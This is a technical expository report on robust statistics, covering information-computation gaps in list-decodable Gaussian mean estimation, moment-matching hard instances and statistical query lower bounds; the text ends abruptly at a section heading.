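# Computational lower bounds for learning from majority-adversarial data

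## Estimating a mean when most of the data are adversarial

Robust statistics is the study of how to learn about a population from data that contain false or corrupted points. Statisticians have worked on it since the 1960s, nearly always assuming that the good points outnumber the bad. In a newer branch of the field, an adversary may have produced most of the dataset. The data still hold enough information for a useful answer, but every known way of extracting the best answer is slow, and a group of theorems called computational lower bounds suggests that this will not change.

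Researchers usually study the question on the simplest estimation task, finding the mean of a Gaussian distribution. The adversary is partly a mathematical convenience, a way to require guarantees that hold whatever the bad points look like, but it can also represent a real attacker. *Robust Statistics* (Bahng and Zhang, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, treats it as a natural model of data poisoning, in which someone who can inspect a training set plants malicious points in it.

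### The problem, and why the answer is a list

Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017), in *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians*, consider a dataset of N points in n-dimensional space. A clean fraction α < 1/2 of the points are independent samples from a Gaussian with unknown mean μ and identity covariance, so they have standard deviation 1 around μ in every direction. An adversary with unlimited computing power may give the other (1 − α)N points any values after seeing the clean ones. The learner knows α and tries to estimate μ, and the error of an estimate is its Euclidean distance from μ.

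A learner cannot reliably estimate the mean with a single guess. Suppose a fraction α = 1/10 of the data is real, and the dataset consists of ten equal Gaussian clouds whose centres are a million units apart. Any one of the clouds could be the real data, with the other nine planted by the adversary. The dataset is the same in all ten cases, so neither more samples nor more computation helps. A learner that names fewer than ten centres leaves out at least one, which could be the true mean, and the adversary can make the resulting error arbitrarily large by moving the clouds further apart.

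The same example suggests an achievable goal, list-decodable mean estimation, in which the learner returns a short list of candidate means, at least one of which must be close to μ. The shortest list that can work has about 1/α candidates. The idea comes from coding theory, where a decoder may return several possible originals for a badly garbled message. Roughly log(1/α) trusted data points are then enough to choose a good candidate from the list, according to *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2020).

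A list of 100/α data points picked at random almost certainly includes a good one. But even a good point can be a poor estimate of the mean, because a Gaussian sample in n dimensions typically lies about √n from its mean, which is 100 units when n = 10,000. The interesting question is how small the error can be without growing with the dimension.

### The optimal error

For a list whose length is polynomial in 1/α, the smallest achievable error is of order √log(1/α), with natural logarithms here and below. This quantity grows very slowly as α shrinks, from 2.1 when one point in a hundred is clean to 3.7 when one in a million is. No amount of data reduces the error below this order. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved both the upper and lower bounds.

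The upper bound comes from a counting argument. It uses a distance u large enough that, along any fixed direction, a Gaussian sample lands u or more from the mean with probability at most α/20. Gaussian tails decay fast enough that u of order √log(1/α) suffices. With N of order n/α³ samples, a similar bound holds for the good points in all directions at once, with at most a fraction α/10 of them lying u or more from μ along each direction. Without knowing which points are good, we can call a location x plausible if some set of αN data points, its supporting set, satisfies this condition with x in place of μ. The true mean is plausible because the good points support it.

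Suppose that two plausible locations are at least 2u apart, and we project everything onto the line through them. No data point can be closer than u to both, so any point in both supporting sets is an exception to the rule for at least one of them. Each set has at most (α/10)·αN exceptions, so the two sets share at most α²N/5 points and are nearly disjoint.

Any set of plausible locations that are all at least 2u from one another has fewer than 5/α members. If there were 5/α such locations, their supporting sets would have 5N members, counted with repeats. There are fewer than 12.5/α² pairs of sets, so overlaps account for at most 2.5N of these members, and the sets together would have to contain at least 2.5N different points, but the dataset has only N. A learner who keeps adding plausible locations to a list, each at least 2u from those already on it, must therefore stop before the list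 reaches 5/α locations. When the learner can add no more, every plausible location, including μ, is within 2u of a location on the list.

For the lower bound, the adversary has to make one dataset consistent with many possible means. A Gaussian with mean μᵢ and density gᵢ can be the clean α fraction of a distribution D exactly when D(x) ≥ α·gᵢ(x) at every point x, because the adversary can then supply the difference. D has room for only 1/α Gaussians if they are far apart, but it can fit more of them if they overlap, because they can share the same probability mass.

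Diakonikolas and colleagues build D by taking the largest of the densities at each point and rescaling. The University of Washington's *Introduction to list-decodable learning* (2025), a set of lecture notes, has a variant that is easier to calculate with. Give half of D's mass to a standard Gaussian g₀ centred at the origin. Place the candidate means at distance r = c√log(1/α) from the origin, for some small constant c, in random directions. In high dimension random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the means end up at least r from one another. The two densities have the ratio

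gᵢ(x)/g₀(x) = exp(x·μᵢ − r²/2),

and so ½g₀ already covers α·gᵢ except where x·μᵢ exceeds log(1/(2α)) + r²/2. For a sample from gᵢ, the quantity x·μᵢ has mean r² and standard deviation r. The uncovered region therefore starts roughly √log(1/α)/c standard deviations out, and only a fraction of about α^(1/(2c²)) of gᵢ lies there. The other half of D's mass is free to patch these shortfalls, and each patch costs at most α times that tiny fraction. Once α is small, D has room for at least (1/α)^(1/(2c²)) candidates.

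With α = 0.01 and c = ½, in a few hundred dimensions, D can contain about 53,000 Gaussians whose means are all more than one standard deviation apart, and any of them could be the clean 1 per cent. A guess can be within half a standard deviation of only one of those means, so if a list has 25,000 guesses, more than half of the means are at least half a standard deviation from every guess.

A list of (1/α)^s guesses must have error of order at least √(log(1/α)/s). For any fixed s, this is √log(1/α) up to a constant, so the optimum holds for lists whose length is polynomial in 1/α. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) shows that much longer lists can make the error arbitrarily small.

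### Why the best list is slow to find

The covering argument shows that a good list exists, but it gives no practical way to find one. To decide whether a location is plausible, the learner must search all subsets of αN data points for one that supports it. With N = 1,000 and α = 0.1, there are more than 10¹³⁹ such subsets. The argument gives no guidance on which subsets to check, and its authors describe the resulting algorithm as taking exponential time.

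Fast methods work from summaries of the data instead. The useful summary that takes the least computation is the mean together with the covariance matrix, from which a computer can quickly find the direction of greatest variance. Too much variance in some direction suggests planted points or several separate clusters, so the algorithm can prune or split the data. The University of Washington's *Efficient algorithms for list-decodable mean estimation* (2025) describes a method of this type that reaches error of order α^(−1/2). This is the best possible error if all one knows about the clean data is a bound on their covariance, but it is far from optimal for Gaussian data. Ignoring constants, the method's error is 10 at α = 0.01, where the optimum is 2.1, and 1,000 at α = one in a million, where the optimum is 3.7.

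These methods stall because the adversary can mask the good points' effect on the covariance matrix. Suppose the good points are centred at distance δ from the average of the whole dataset. Their displacement adds αδ² to the variance in that direction. When δ is far above α^(−1/2), the variance is conspicuously larger than the expected value of 1. When δ is a little below α^(−1/2), the adversary can bunch its own points more tightly so that the total variance is exactly 1 and the covariance matrix looks ordinary.

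Higher moments are more sensitive to a displacement of the good points. The k-th moment of a distribution on a line is the average of xᵏ, and for a standard Gaussian the second, fourth and sixth moments are 1, 3 and 15. If a fraction α of the points are good and they are displaced by δ, they add about αδᵏ to the k-th moment. At α = 0.01, a displacement of 10 adds 1 to the second moment, which the adversary can hide, but it adds 100 to the fourth, compared with the Gaussian value of 3.

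As a rough rule, a displacement of size δ can go undetected in the k-th moment if αδᵏ is below the Gaussian's own k-th moment. At α = 0.01, this limits δ to 10 for k = 2, 4.2 for k = 4 and 3.1 for k = 10, after which the limit stops falling. For general α, the limit is of order √k·α^(−1/k). It is smallest when k is about 2·log(1/α), where it matches the optimal error of order √log(1/α). About log(1/α) moments therefore provide the information missing from the covariance matrix.

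The first difficulty is the number of moments. In n dimensions the learner does not know in advance which direction to examine, and the k-th moments are the averages of all products of k coordinates, or equivalently of polynomials of degree k in the coordinates. With 100 coordinates there are 5,050 products of degree 2, 4.4 million of degree 4 and about 43 trillion of degree 10. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) describe a second difficulty in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*. For degree 2, finding the worst direction is a routine eigenvalue computation, but for higher degrees, checking that an arbitrary set of points has small moments in every direction appears to be intractable. The known algorithms avoid this difficulty only by using special properties of the Gaussian.

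An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is at most a fixed power of the size of the problem, here measured by n and 1/α. Moment methods of a fixed degree k run in polynomial time, about n to a power proportional to k, and reach error of roughly α^(−1/k). To reduce the error to √log(1/α), the degree has to grow with log(1/α), and the running time becomes n raised to a power of order log(1/α). This growth is called quasi-polynomial because the exponent is logarithmic in the problem's parameters. It is much slower than exponential growth, and for a fixed α it is polynomial in n, but the exponent increases as the clean fraction α shrinks. An algorithm in *List-Decodable Sparse Mean Estimation via Difference-of-Pairs Filtering* (2022) reaches the optimal error in quasi-polynomial time.

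The covering argument needs only about n/α³ samples, while the efficient methods need far more samples and time to reach the same error. This kind of difference between what is possible in principle with the data and what efficient algorithms achieve is called an information-computation gap.

### How to argue that a gap is real

A gap between theory and known algorithms may only mean that nobody has found a better algorithm yet. For this problem, the only efficient algorithm known in early 2017 had an error of about α^(−1/2). By November, Diakonikolas and colleagues had polynomial-time algorithms that replaced the exponent −1/2 with any negative constant, however close to zero.

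The ideal remedy would be a proof that no polynomial-time algorithm reaches the optimal error. But such a proof would resolve the P versus NP problem (Wein, 2025, *Computational Complexity of Statistics*). That problem asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. If the answer were yes, exhaustive searches like the one for supporting sets would have shortcuts. The question was still open on 28 November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026).

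Computer scientists usually get around this by showing that a problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for everything in NP. This method is poorly suited to statistical problems because NP-hardness concerns the worst possible input, while the inputs here are random samples. A reduction would have to turn instances of some hard problem into data with the right distribution, and the artificial gadgets used in worst-case reductions distort that distribution, as *Average-Case Lower Bounds for Learning Sparse Mixtures, Robust Estimation and Semirandom Adversaries* (2019) explains. However, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) does base some computational-statistical gaps on NP-hardness.

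That leaves two main ways to give evidence of hardness, both discussed in *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026). One is to reduce a random problem that researchers already believe is hard to the problem at hand. The other is to fix a broad class of algorithms and prove that they all fail. Most of the evidence for information-computation gaps has come from the second approach. The two most important classes for estimating a Gaussian mean are statistical query algorithms, which access the data only through approximate averages, and low-degree polynomials in the samples. Proofs that these classes fail are unconditional, in that they require no assumption about P and NP. Their strength as evidence depends on how many real algorithms the class includes. Diakonikolas and Kane say that the statistical query class includes nearly every statistical algorithm with a proven guarantee.

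## A hard instance that hides the good data in one direction

To prove that a class of algorithms fails at a task, it is enough to find one family of inputs on which they all fail. The computational lower bounds for list-decodable mean estimation use a single such family. Its data follow a standard Gaussian in every direction except one, and the adversary arranges its points so that simple statistics look Gaussian in that direction too. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017) introduced the construction for other problems, such as learning mixtures of Gaussians. Later that year, Diakonikolas and colleagues adapted it to list-decoding in the paper that also established the optimal error.

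### Planting the good data

Choose a direction at random and represent it by a vector v of length 1. Let A be a distribution on the line of the form

A = αN(μ, 1) + (1 − α)E,

where N(μ, 1) is the Gaussian with mean μ and variance 1, and E is any distribution the adversary likes. To generate a data point, draw a number ξ from A, draw a standard Gaussian vector g in the n − 1 directions perpendicular to v, and output x = ξv + g. The density of x is

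P_v(x) = A(v·x) · exp(−‖x − (v·x)v‖²/2) / (2π)^((n−1)/2).

With probability α, the point x is clean: ξ is drawn from N(μ, 1), and x is then a sample from an n-dimensional Gaussian with identity covariance and mean μv. From here on, μ is a number, the distance of the true mean μv from the origin. The adversary supplies the remaining points, imitating the clean data in the directions perpendicular to v and choosing only E. To do this it must know v, which the model allows because the adversary sees the clean points first.

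To hide v, the adversary has to choose E so that it cancels the good data's effect on the mean and variance along v. Suppose α = 0.01, μ = 5 and E is a standard Gaussian. The mean of the whole dataset then moves by 0.05 along v, and the variance along v is about 1.25, compared with 1 in every perpendicular direction. Given enough samples, an algorithm can find v from the covariance matrix.

### Non-Gaussian component analysis

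Finding such a direction is a problem with a history of its own. Blanchard, Kawanabe and colleagues (2006) introduced non-Gaussian component analysis (NGCA) as a preprocessing step for high-dimensional data, and Tan and Vershynin (2018), in *Polynomial Time and Sample Complexity for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*, studied how to find the subspace on which data are not Gaussian. Lower bounds use a simpler version, in which there is at most one such direction and the task is only to detect it. A tester receives N samples and must decide between two hypotheses:

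- Under the null hypothesis, all samples come from the standard Gaussian N(0, I).
- Under the alternative, someone picks v uniformly at random, and all samples then come from P_v.

The tester knows A but not v. The problem has become a standard tool for proving hardness. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) and *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) both rely on it.

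A good list-decoder would solve this test. If it returns a list with a candidate within μ/2 of the true mean μv, that candidate points within 30 degrees of v. The tester can project a fresh batch of data onto each candidate's direction and check whether any projection departs from a Gaussian. This takes little time with a short list, so if the test is hard, list-decoding to error μ/2 is hard too. The argument works only for an error well below μ, because a list containing only the origin already has error μ.

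The difficulty here is purely computational. P_v determines v, except possibly for its sign. In the lower bound on the optimal error, by contrast, many different means fitted the same distribution, so no amount of data could separate them. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2025) note in *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* that, under mild assumptions on A, order n samples are enough to solve the test in principle.

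Order n samples can also be necessary. A lemma in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) shows that no test of any kind is reliable with far fewer than n samples if A has mean 0 and a bounded chi-squared distance from the Gaussian. This distance is the integral of (A(x) − G(x))²/G(x), where G is the standard Gaussian density.

### Matching two moments

The simplest useful disguise takes E to be a Gaussian with mean m and variance s², and chooses these two numbers so that A has mean 0 and variance 1. The conditions are

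αμ + (1 − α)m = 0,

α(μ² + 1) + (1 − α)(m² + s²) = 1,

and they have the solution

m = −αμ/(1 − α), s² = 1 − αμ²/(1 − α)².

For α = 0.01 and μ = 5, this gives m = −0.0505 and s² = 0.745. The adversary's 99 per cent of the data is slightly off-centre and slightly narrower than a standard Gaussian, which balances the clean 1 per cent. The mean of the mixture is 0.01 × 5 − 0.99 × 0.0505 = 0. Its second moment is 0.01 × 26 + 0.99 × (0.0026 + 0.7449), or 0.26 + 0.74 = 1. In n dimensions P_v therefore has mean zero and identity covariance, like the standard Gaussian. The sample mean and covariance converge to the same values under both hypotheses, so an analyst who computes only these learns nothing about v.

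The third moment of the data is 1.29, whereas that of a standard Gaussian is 0. A Gaussian with mean m and variance s² has third moment m³ + 3ms², so the clean points contribute 0.01 × (125 + 15) = 1.40 and the adversary's points contribute about −0.11.

Two moments can match for any μ up to the point where s² reaches zero, which is

μ = (1 − α)/√α.

At α = 0.01 this is 9.9. The formula for s² depends only on the mean and variance of E, so no other choice of E allows a larger μ. At the limit, E shrinks to a single point at −0.1. For any larger μ, the variance along v exceeds 1 whatever the adversary does. This limit on μ is the exact form of the α^(−1/2) barrier for methods that use only the covariance matrix.

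### Why the unknown direction makes detection hard

A tester who knew v could project the data onto it and work in one dimension. In the example with μ = 5, 1,000 samples would be plenty, regardless of the original number of dimensions. About ten of them are clean, and about eight of those have projections above 4. If all 1,000 projections were standard Gaussian, the expected number above 4 would be 0.03.

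If the tester instead projects onto a random direction at an angle θ to v, cos θ is typically about 1/√n in size, or 0.01 when n = 10,000. The projection is cos θ times ξ plus sin θ times Gaussian noise, so its third moment is 1.29·cos³θ, or about 1.3 millionths. The average of the cubes of N standard Gaussian samples has standard deviation √(15/N), so the tester would need about nine trillion samples to bring that down to the size of the third moment.

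Other statistics of the projection do no better, as Diakonikolas and colleagues showed in their statistical query paper. Their proof uses the Hermite polynomials, which begin

He₀ = 1, He₁ = x, He₂ = x² − 1, He₃ = x³ − 3x,

and are orthogonal under the Gaussian, meaning that the product of any two different ones averages to zero. Any A with a finite chi-squared distance from the Gaussian equals G(x) times a series in these polynomials. If A matches k moments of the Gaussian, the terms of degree 1 to k vanish. Projecting at an angle θ multiplies the term of degree i by cosⁱθ, so every remaining term shrinks by a factor of at least cos^(k+1)θ. For the projected distribution Q this gives

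χ²(Q, N(0,1)) ≤ (cos θ)^(2(k+1)) · χ²(A, N(0,1)).

With two matched moments and cos θ = 0.01, the chi-squared distance falls by a factor of 10¹². At θ = 30°, the third moment is still 65 per cent of its full value, so a rough candidate from a list-decoder is good enough for the test.

Repeatedly guessing a direction at random does not help much, because in 1,000 dimensions a random direction comes within 60 degrees of v with probability below 10⁻⁶⁰. Searching a fine grid of directions works by turning the problem into many one-dimensional tests, but the number of directions grows exponentially with n.

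The alternative to guessing is to compute moments in all directions at once. The moment tensor of order j is the table of averages of all products of j coordinates. For j = 1 it is the mean, and for data with mean zero the tensor of order 2 is the covariance matrix. If A matches the first k moments of the Gaussian, all tensors of P_v up to order k are identical to those of N(0, I). The first possible difference is at order k + 1, where the entry for coordinates i₁, …, i₍ₖ₊₁₎ differs from its Gaussian value by

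Δ · v_{i₁} · v_{i₂} ⋯ v_{i₍ₖ₊₁₎},

with Δ the difference between the (k+1)-th moments of A and the standard Gaussian.

This tensor has n^(k+1) entries. A coordinate of v is typically about 1/√n in size, so a typical entry has a signal of only Δ·n^(−(k+1)/2). In the two-moment example with n = 100, the order-3 tensor has a million entries, of which 171,700 are distinct, and the signal in a typical entry is 0.0013. Estimating one entry from N samples gives an error of about 1/√N, so detecting the signal in a single entry takes about 600,000 samples. No small group of entries contains much information about v, and Diakonikolas and colleagues argue that a learner has to approximate essentially all the entries.

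Matching one more moment multiplies the number of entries by n and, ignoring the change in Δ, divides the typical signal in each entry by √n. The adversary therefore wants to match as many moments as possible.

### Matching k moments

The general result is a lemma from the list-decoding paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues. For every k there is a constant c_k > 0 such that, for all sufficiently small α, some distribution A = αN(μ, 1) + (1 − α)E with

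μ = c_k · α^(−1/k)

has the same first k moments as the standard Gaussian. The density of E can also be at most twice the standard Gaussian density everywhere.

The proof begins with the careless choice, E equal to the standard Gaussian, and repairs it. Let Z be a standard Gaussian number. The clean points push the i-th moment of A away from its Gaussian value by

α(E[(Z + μ)ⁱ] − E[Zⁱ]),

where E[ ] denotes an average. For large μ this is about αμⁱ. The adversary can cancel it by moving some of its own probability around within the interval [−1, 1]. Outside the interval E keeps the Gaussian density G, and inside it

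(1 − α)E(x) = (1 − α)G(x) + p(x),

where p is a polynomial of degree k that satisfies

∫₋₁¹ p(x)xⁱ dx = −α(E[(Z + μ)ⁱ] − E[Zⁱ]) for i = 0, 1, …, k.

These k + 1 linear equations in the k + 1 coefficients of p always have exactly one solution. The equation for i = 0 makes p integrate to zero, so the total probability remains 1. The others make the first k moments of A correct.

A large p could make E negative, and then E would not be a probability density. On [−1, 1] the Gaussian density is at least 0.242, its value at the two ends. So E is non-negative if |p(x)| ≤ 0.242(1 − α) throughout the interval, and the same condition keeps E at most twice the Gaussian density.

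To bound p, expand it in Legendre polynomials, which begin

P₀ = 1, P₁ = x, P₂ = (3x² − 1)/2.

They are orthogonal on [−1, 1] with equal weight at every point, and their absolute values never exceed 1 there. If p = Σ aᵢPᵢ, then |p| is at most Σ|aᵢ| on the interval. Orthogonality gives each coefficient as

aᵢ = ((2i + 1)/2) ∫₋₁¹ p(x)Pᵢ(x) dx = −α((2i + 1)/2)(E[Pᵢ(Z + μ)] − E[Pᵢ(Z)]).

The second equality holds because Pᵢ is a polynomial in x of degree at most k, and the moment equations specify the integral of p against each power of x up to k.

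Hermite polynomials are convenient for the last difference because a shift acts on them very simply: E[Heⱼ(Z + μ)] = μʲ. Write Pᵢ = Σⱼ bᵢⱼHeⱼ/√(j!). The term for j = 0 cancels, which leaves

E[Pᵢ(Z + μ)] − E[Pᵢ(Z)] = Σⱼ₌₁ⁱ bᵢⱼμʲ/√(j!).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most (Σⱼ bᵢⱼ²)^(1/2) · (Σⱼ μ²ʲ/j!)^(1/2) in absolute value. The first factor is at most the square root of E[Pᵢ(Z)²], a finite number that depends only on i. For μ ≥ 1 the second is at most √e·μⁱ. Each |aᵢ| is therefore at most a constant times αμⁱ, and adding them up gives

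|p(x)| ≤ C_k · αμᵏ on [−1, 1],

for some constant C_k. Choosing μ = c_k·α^(−1/k) with c_k small enough keeps the right-hand side within the permitted 0.242(1 − α), which completes the proof.

For k = 2, the coefficients can be found by hand and are a₁ = −1.5αμ and a₂ = −3.75αμ². The polynomial is most negative at x = 1, where E first touches zero as μ grows. At α = 0.01 this happens at μ = 2.3, compared with 9.9 for a single point. The general construction works for every k, but its μ is about four times smaller here because moving probability within [−1, 1] changes the second moment only slightly, so the correction has to be large.

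The original paper states the lemma with μ of order (kα)^(−1/k), but the bound it proves on p, of order α(2kμ)ᵏ, supports only μ of order α^(−1/k)/k. The two differ by a constant factor for fixed k, but the difference matters if k grows. *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) restates the lemma with an unspecified constant for each k, as this report does.

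The difference matters when k is of order log(1/α), the number of moments that would bring the distance down to the optimal error. For such k, α^(−1/k) is a constant, and dividing it by k leaves μ below 1 for small α. The bound as proved gives a useful μ only for k up to order log(1/α)/log log(1/α).

### How far the construction can go

For even k, the k-th powers of the adversary's points are never negative, so they cannot cancel the clean points' contribution to the k-th moment. The earlier rough limit on a hidden displacement, of order √k·α^(−1/k), therefore holds whatever E the adversary chooses, and no other choice could improve the power of α in the lemma.

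To match four moments, the clean points' contribution to the fourth moment, which is exactly α(μ⁴ + 6μ² + 3), must not exceed the Gaussian value of 3. In the example with α = 0.01 and μ = 5, it is 7.78. The adversary could still match the Gaussian's third moment in that example by giving E a long negative tail, but it could not match the fourth.

| Clean fraction α | Moments matched | Largest μ from the polynomial recipe | Upper limit on μ for any E |
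|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 2.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 0.37 | 3.8 |
| One in a million | 2 | 254 | 1,000 |
| One in a million | 4 | 10.3 | 42 |

The list-decoding algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues uses the same limit. It searches for degree-d polynomials whose variance over the dataset is too large, and these variances depend on moments up to order 2d. If no such polynomial exists, the sample mean is within about α^(−1/(2d)) of the true mean, up to logarithmic factors and a constant depending on d.

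Matching more moments at a fixed α requires the true mean to be closer to the origin. With one clean point in a hundred, the polynomial recipe can match four moments only for μ up to 0.37. Such an instance may well be hard to detect, but it is useless as a lower bound for list-decoding, because a learner who guesses the origin has an error of at most 0.37, well below √log(1/α) ≈ 2.1. With one clean point in a million, the recipe can match four moments with the true mean 10.3 from the origin, well above √log(1/α) ≈ 3.7.

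If A had to match every moment of the standard Gaussian, it would be the standard Gaussian, and μ would have to be zero. For any positive μ, the density of αN(μ, 1) exceeds that of N(0, 1) far enough to the right, so N(0, 1) cannot be a mixture that includes N(μ, 1) with weight α, however small α is.

The dimension n also limits the lower bound. Searching through all directions takes time exponential in n, regardless of how many moments match, so a lower bound of n^k on the running time would be false once k is comparable to n.

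Matching moments alone also does not defeat every fast algorithm. When A consists of isolated points, lattice-based algorithms can find v in polynomial time from order n samples, even if many moments match, as Diakonikolas and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper. The A in the lemma does not consist of isolated points, since it contains a Gaussian of variance 1 and the rest of it has a density at most twice the standard Gaussian's.

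## The lower bound for statistical query algorithms

An algorithm in the statistical query (SQ) model chooses functions of a single data point and receives approximate values of their averages, without access to individual points. Michael Kearns introduced the model in the 1990s to design learning algorithms that tolerate mislabelled examples. *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques* (Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues, 2012) extended it to any problem whose input consists of independent samples from an unknown distribution. The hard instance for list-decoding has this form, since its points are independent samples from P_v.

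### Two oracles

In the basic version of the model, the algorithm sends queries to an oracle called STAT(τ), where τ is the tolerance. A query is any function f of one data point with values between −1 and 1. The oracle returns a number within τ of the true average of f, which may be the least helpful number in that range. The algorithm may base each query on earlier answers and do unlimited computation between queries, so a lower bound concerns only the number of queries and their tolerance.

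Anyone with real data can imitate STAT(τ) by averaging f over about 1/τ² samples, because the average of N bounded values is typically off by about 1/√N. A tolerance of 0.01 corresponds to about 10,000 samples.

For rare events, this conversion overstates the number of samples needed. Take the earlier example with α = 0.01, μ = 5 and two matched moments, and suppose the algorithm is given v. Let f(x) be 1 if v·x > 4 and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0.0084 under P_v and 0.00003 under the standard Gaussian. Telling these apart with STAT requires a tolerance below 0.0042, which corresponds to 57,000 samples, although 1,000 real samples would be enough.

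Feldman and colleagues therefore defined a second oracle, VSTAT(t), for functions with values between 0 and 1. If the true average is p, the oracle's answer is within

max(1/t, √(p(1 − p)/t))

of it. When f takes only the values 0 and 1, the second term is the standard deviation of an average over t samples. In the example, VSTAT(1,000) returns at least 0.0055 under P_v and at most 0.0011 under the Gaussian. The number t can be read directly as a sample size, and the survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) interprets it this way. In strength, VSTAT(t) lies between STAT(1/√t) and STAT(1/t).

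### Which algorithms fit the model

Many standard methods use the data only through averages. Principal component analysis starts from the covariance matrix, whose entries are averages of products of two coordinates. Moment methods average products of more coordinates, and gradient descent averages the gradients of the individual losses. Feldman and colleagues also list k-means, expectation maximisation and other forms of local search, Markov chain Monte Carlo and simulated annealing. Some of these methods average unbounded functions, so an SQ version has to rescale the functions and cut off extreme values.

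Algorithms that discard suspicious points can also fit the statistical query (SQ) model. If the rule for discarding a point depends only on that point and on earlier averages, later queries can include the rule in f. In their statistical query paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues report that every known algorithm with a non-trivial guarantee for learning Gaussian mixtures or robustly learning a single Gaussian is an SQ algorithm or easy to convert into one.

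Feldman and colleagues knew of only one algorithm that provably has no SQ counterpart, Gaussian elimination over a finite field. Given enough examples of whether a hidden set of bits has an even or odd sum, Gaussian elimination finds the set by solving linear equations. This requires combining individual examples exactly, which SQ algorithms cannot do because they receive only averages. Kearns proved that any SQ algorithm needs exponentially many queries for this task. The lattice-based algorithms mentioned earlier are also outside the SQ model.

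An oracle whose answers are chosen to be unhelpful may seem unrealistic, so Feldman and colleagues also studied one that draws a fresh sample for each query and correctly returns one bit about it. They showed that VSTAT can simulate t such answers if its parameter is a constant times t. Their lower bounds for VSTAT therefore also apply to algorithms that extract one bit from each sample and never reuse a sample.

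The main application in their paper was the planted clique problem, in which someone hides a fully connected group of vertices in a random graph on n vertices. Polynomial-time algorithms can find the group if it has at least about √n members. For groups smaller by a factor n^δ, for any constant δ > 0, the fastest algorithm known at the time took n^(O(log n)) steps. Feldman and colleagues proved a matching bound for a bipartite version, in which the graph amounts to n samples. Any SQ algorithm needs n^(Ω(log n)) queries, even to VSTAT(n^(1+δ)), an oracle more accurate than n samples would be. (O and Ω mean at most and at least a constant times the quantity in brackets.) The SQ bound thus matched the limit that other methods had reached, which had then stood for two decades, according to the 2020 survey.

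### Measuring the overlap of two hidden directions

In the proof of the lower bound for list-decoding, the oracle answers each query f with the average of f under the standard Gaussian N(0, I) whenever this is within τ of the average under P_v, where v is the true direction. An algorithm that receives only such answers learns nothing about v except that these answers were permitted. The proof has to show that, for each query, only a few directions require a different answer.

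It starts by measuring how similar the distributions for two directions u and v are. Write G_n for the density of N(0, I) in n dimensions. The correlation of P_u and P_v is

corr(u, v) = ∫ P_u(x)P_v(x)/G_n(x) dx − 1.

This equals the Gaussian average of (P_u/G_n − 1)(P_v/G_n − 1), so it is large when P_u and P_v depart from the Gaussian in the same places. For u = v it is the chi-squared distance of A from the one-dimensional Gaussian, written χ² from here on. In their statistical query paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that if A matches k moments of the Gaussian, then

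|corr(u, v)| ≤ |u·v|^(k+1) · χ².

To see why, let θ be the angle between u and v, so that cos θ = u·v. In every direction perpendicular to both, P_u and P_v are standard Gaussian, and those coordinates integrate to 1. What remains is an integral over the plane containing u and v. Integrating out one more coordinate gives

corr(u, v) + 1 = ∫ A(x)A_θ(x)/G(x) dx,

where A_θ is the distribution of the data from P_v projected onto u. The Hermite series for A has no terms of degree 1 to k, so it can be written as

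A = G · (1 + Σ aᵢHeᵢ/√(i!)), with the sum over i > k.

Projection multiplies each aᵢ by cosⁱθ, as before, and the orthogonality of the Hermite polynomials leaves

corr(u, v) = Σ aᵢ² cosⁱθ and χ² = Σ aᵢ².

Every term in the first sum has i ≥ k + 1, so the sum is at most |cos θ|^(k+1) times χ² in absolute value. With two matched moments and u·v = 0.1, the correlation is at most a thousandth of χ².

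### Finding many nearly perpendicular directions

In n dimensions, at most n directions can be mutually perpendicular, but exponentially many can be nearly perpendicular. For two random unit vectors u and v, the probability that |u·v| ≥ t is at most 2exp(−nt²/2). Among M random directions there are fewer than M²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs with |u·v| ≥ t is below M²exp(−nt²/2). If this is less than 1, some choice of M directions has no such pair.

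For n = 10,000 and t = 0.1, M can be 70 billion, with every pair within 6 degrees of perpendicular. In general, fix a small number ε > 0 and take t = n^(ε−1/2), slightly more than the typical size of u·v. The argument then gives a set S of about exp(n^(2ε)/4) directions. Any two of them have correlation at most

γ = n^(−(k+1)(1/2−ε)) · χ².

### How many directions one query can rule out

Suppose that for m of the directions in S, the average of f under P_v exceeds its Gaussian average by more than τ. Adding up these m differences gives

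mτ < E[f · Σ(P_v/G_n − 1)],

where the sum runs over the m directions and E is an average under N(0, I). Since |f| ≤ 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the square of the right-hand side by the average of (Σ(P_v/G_n − 1))². Multiplied out, this average is the sum of the correlations of all m² pairs. The m pairs of a direction with itself contribute χ² each and the others at most γ each, so

m²τ² < mχ² + m²γ.

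With τ² = 2γ, it follows that m < χ²/γ. The same bound holds for directions whose average falls short of the Gaussian one by more than τ. So a query with tolerance √(2γ) rules out fewer than

2χ²/γ = 2n^((k+1)(1/2−ε))

directions. For fixed k this is a power of n, whereas S is exponentially large. In the set of 70 billion directions, with two matched moments, each query rules out fewer than 2,000, so eliminating them all would take at least 35 million queries.

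Feldman and colleagues generalized this kind of counting with a quantity called the statistical dimension. The version that Diakonikolas and colleagues use starts with a reference distribution, here N(0, I), and a family of possible inputs. The dimension is the largest m such that, whatever output an algorithm produces, at least m members of the family make that output wrong and have low correlation with one another. If the dimension is high, an algorithm needs many queries or a small tolerance. The planted clique result required a finer version, based on average correlations in large subsets rather than on the worst pair.

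### A list serves few directions

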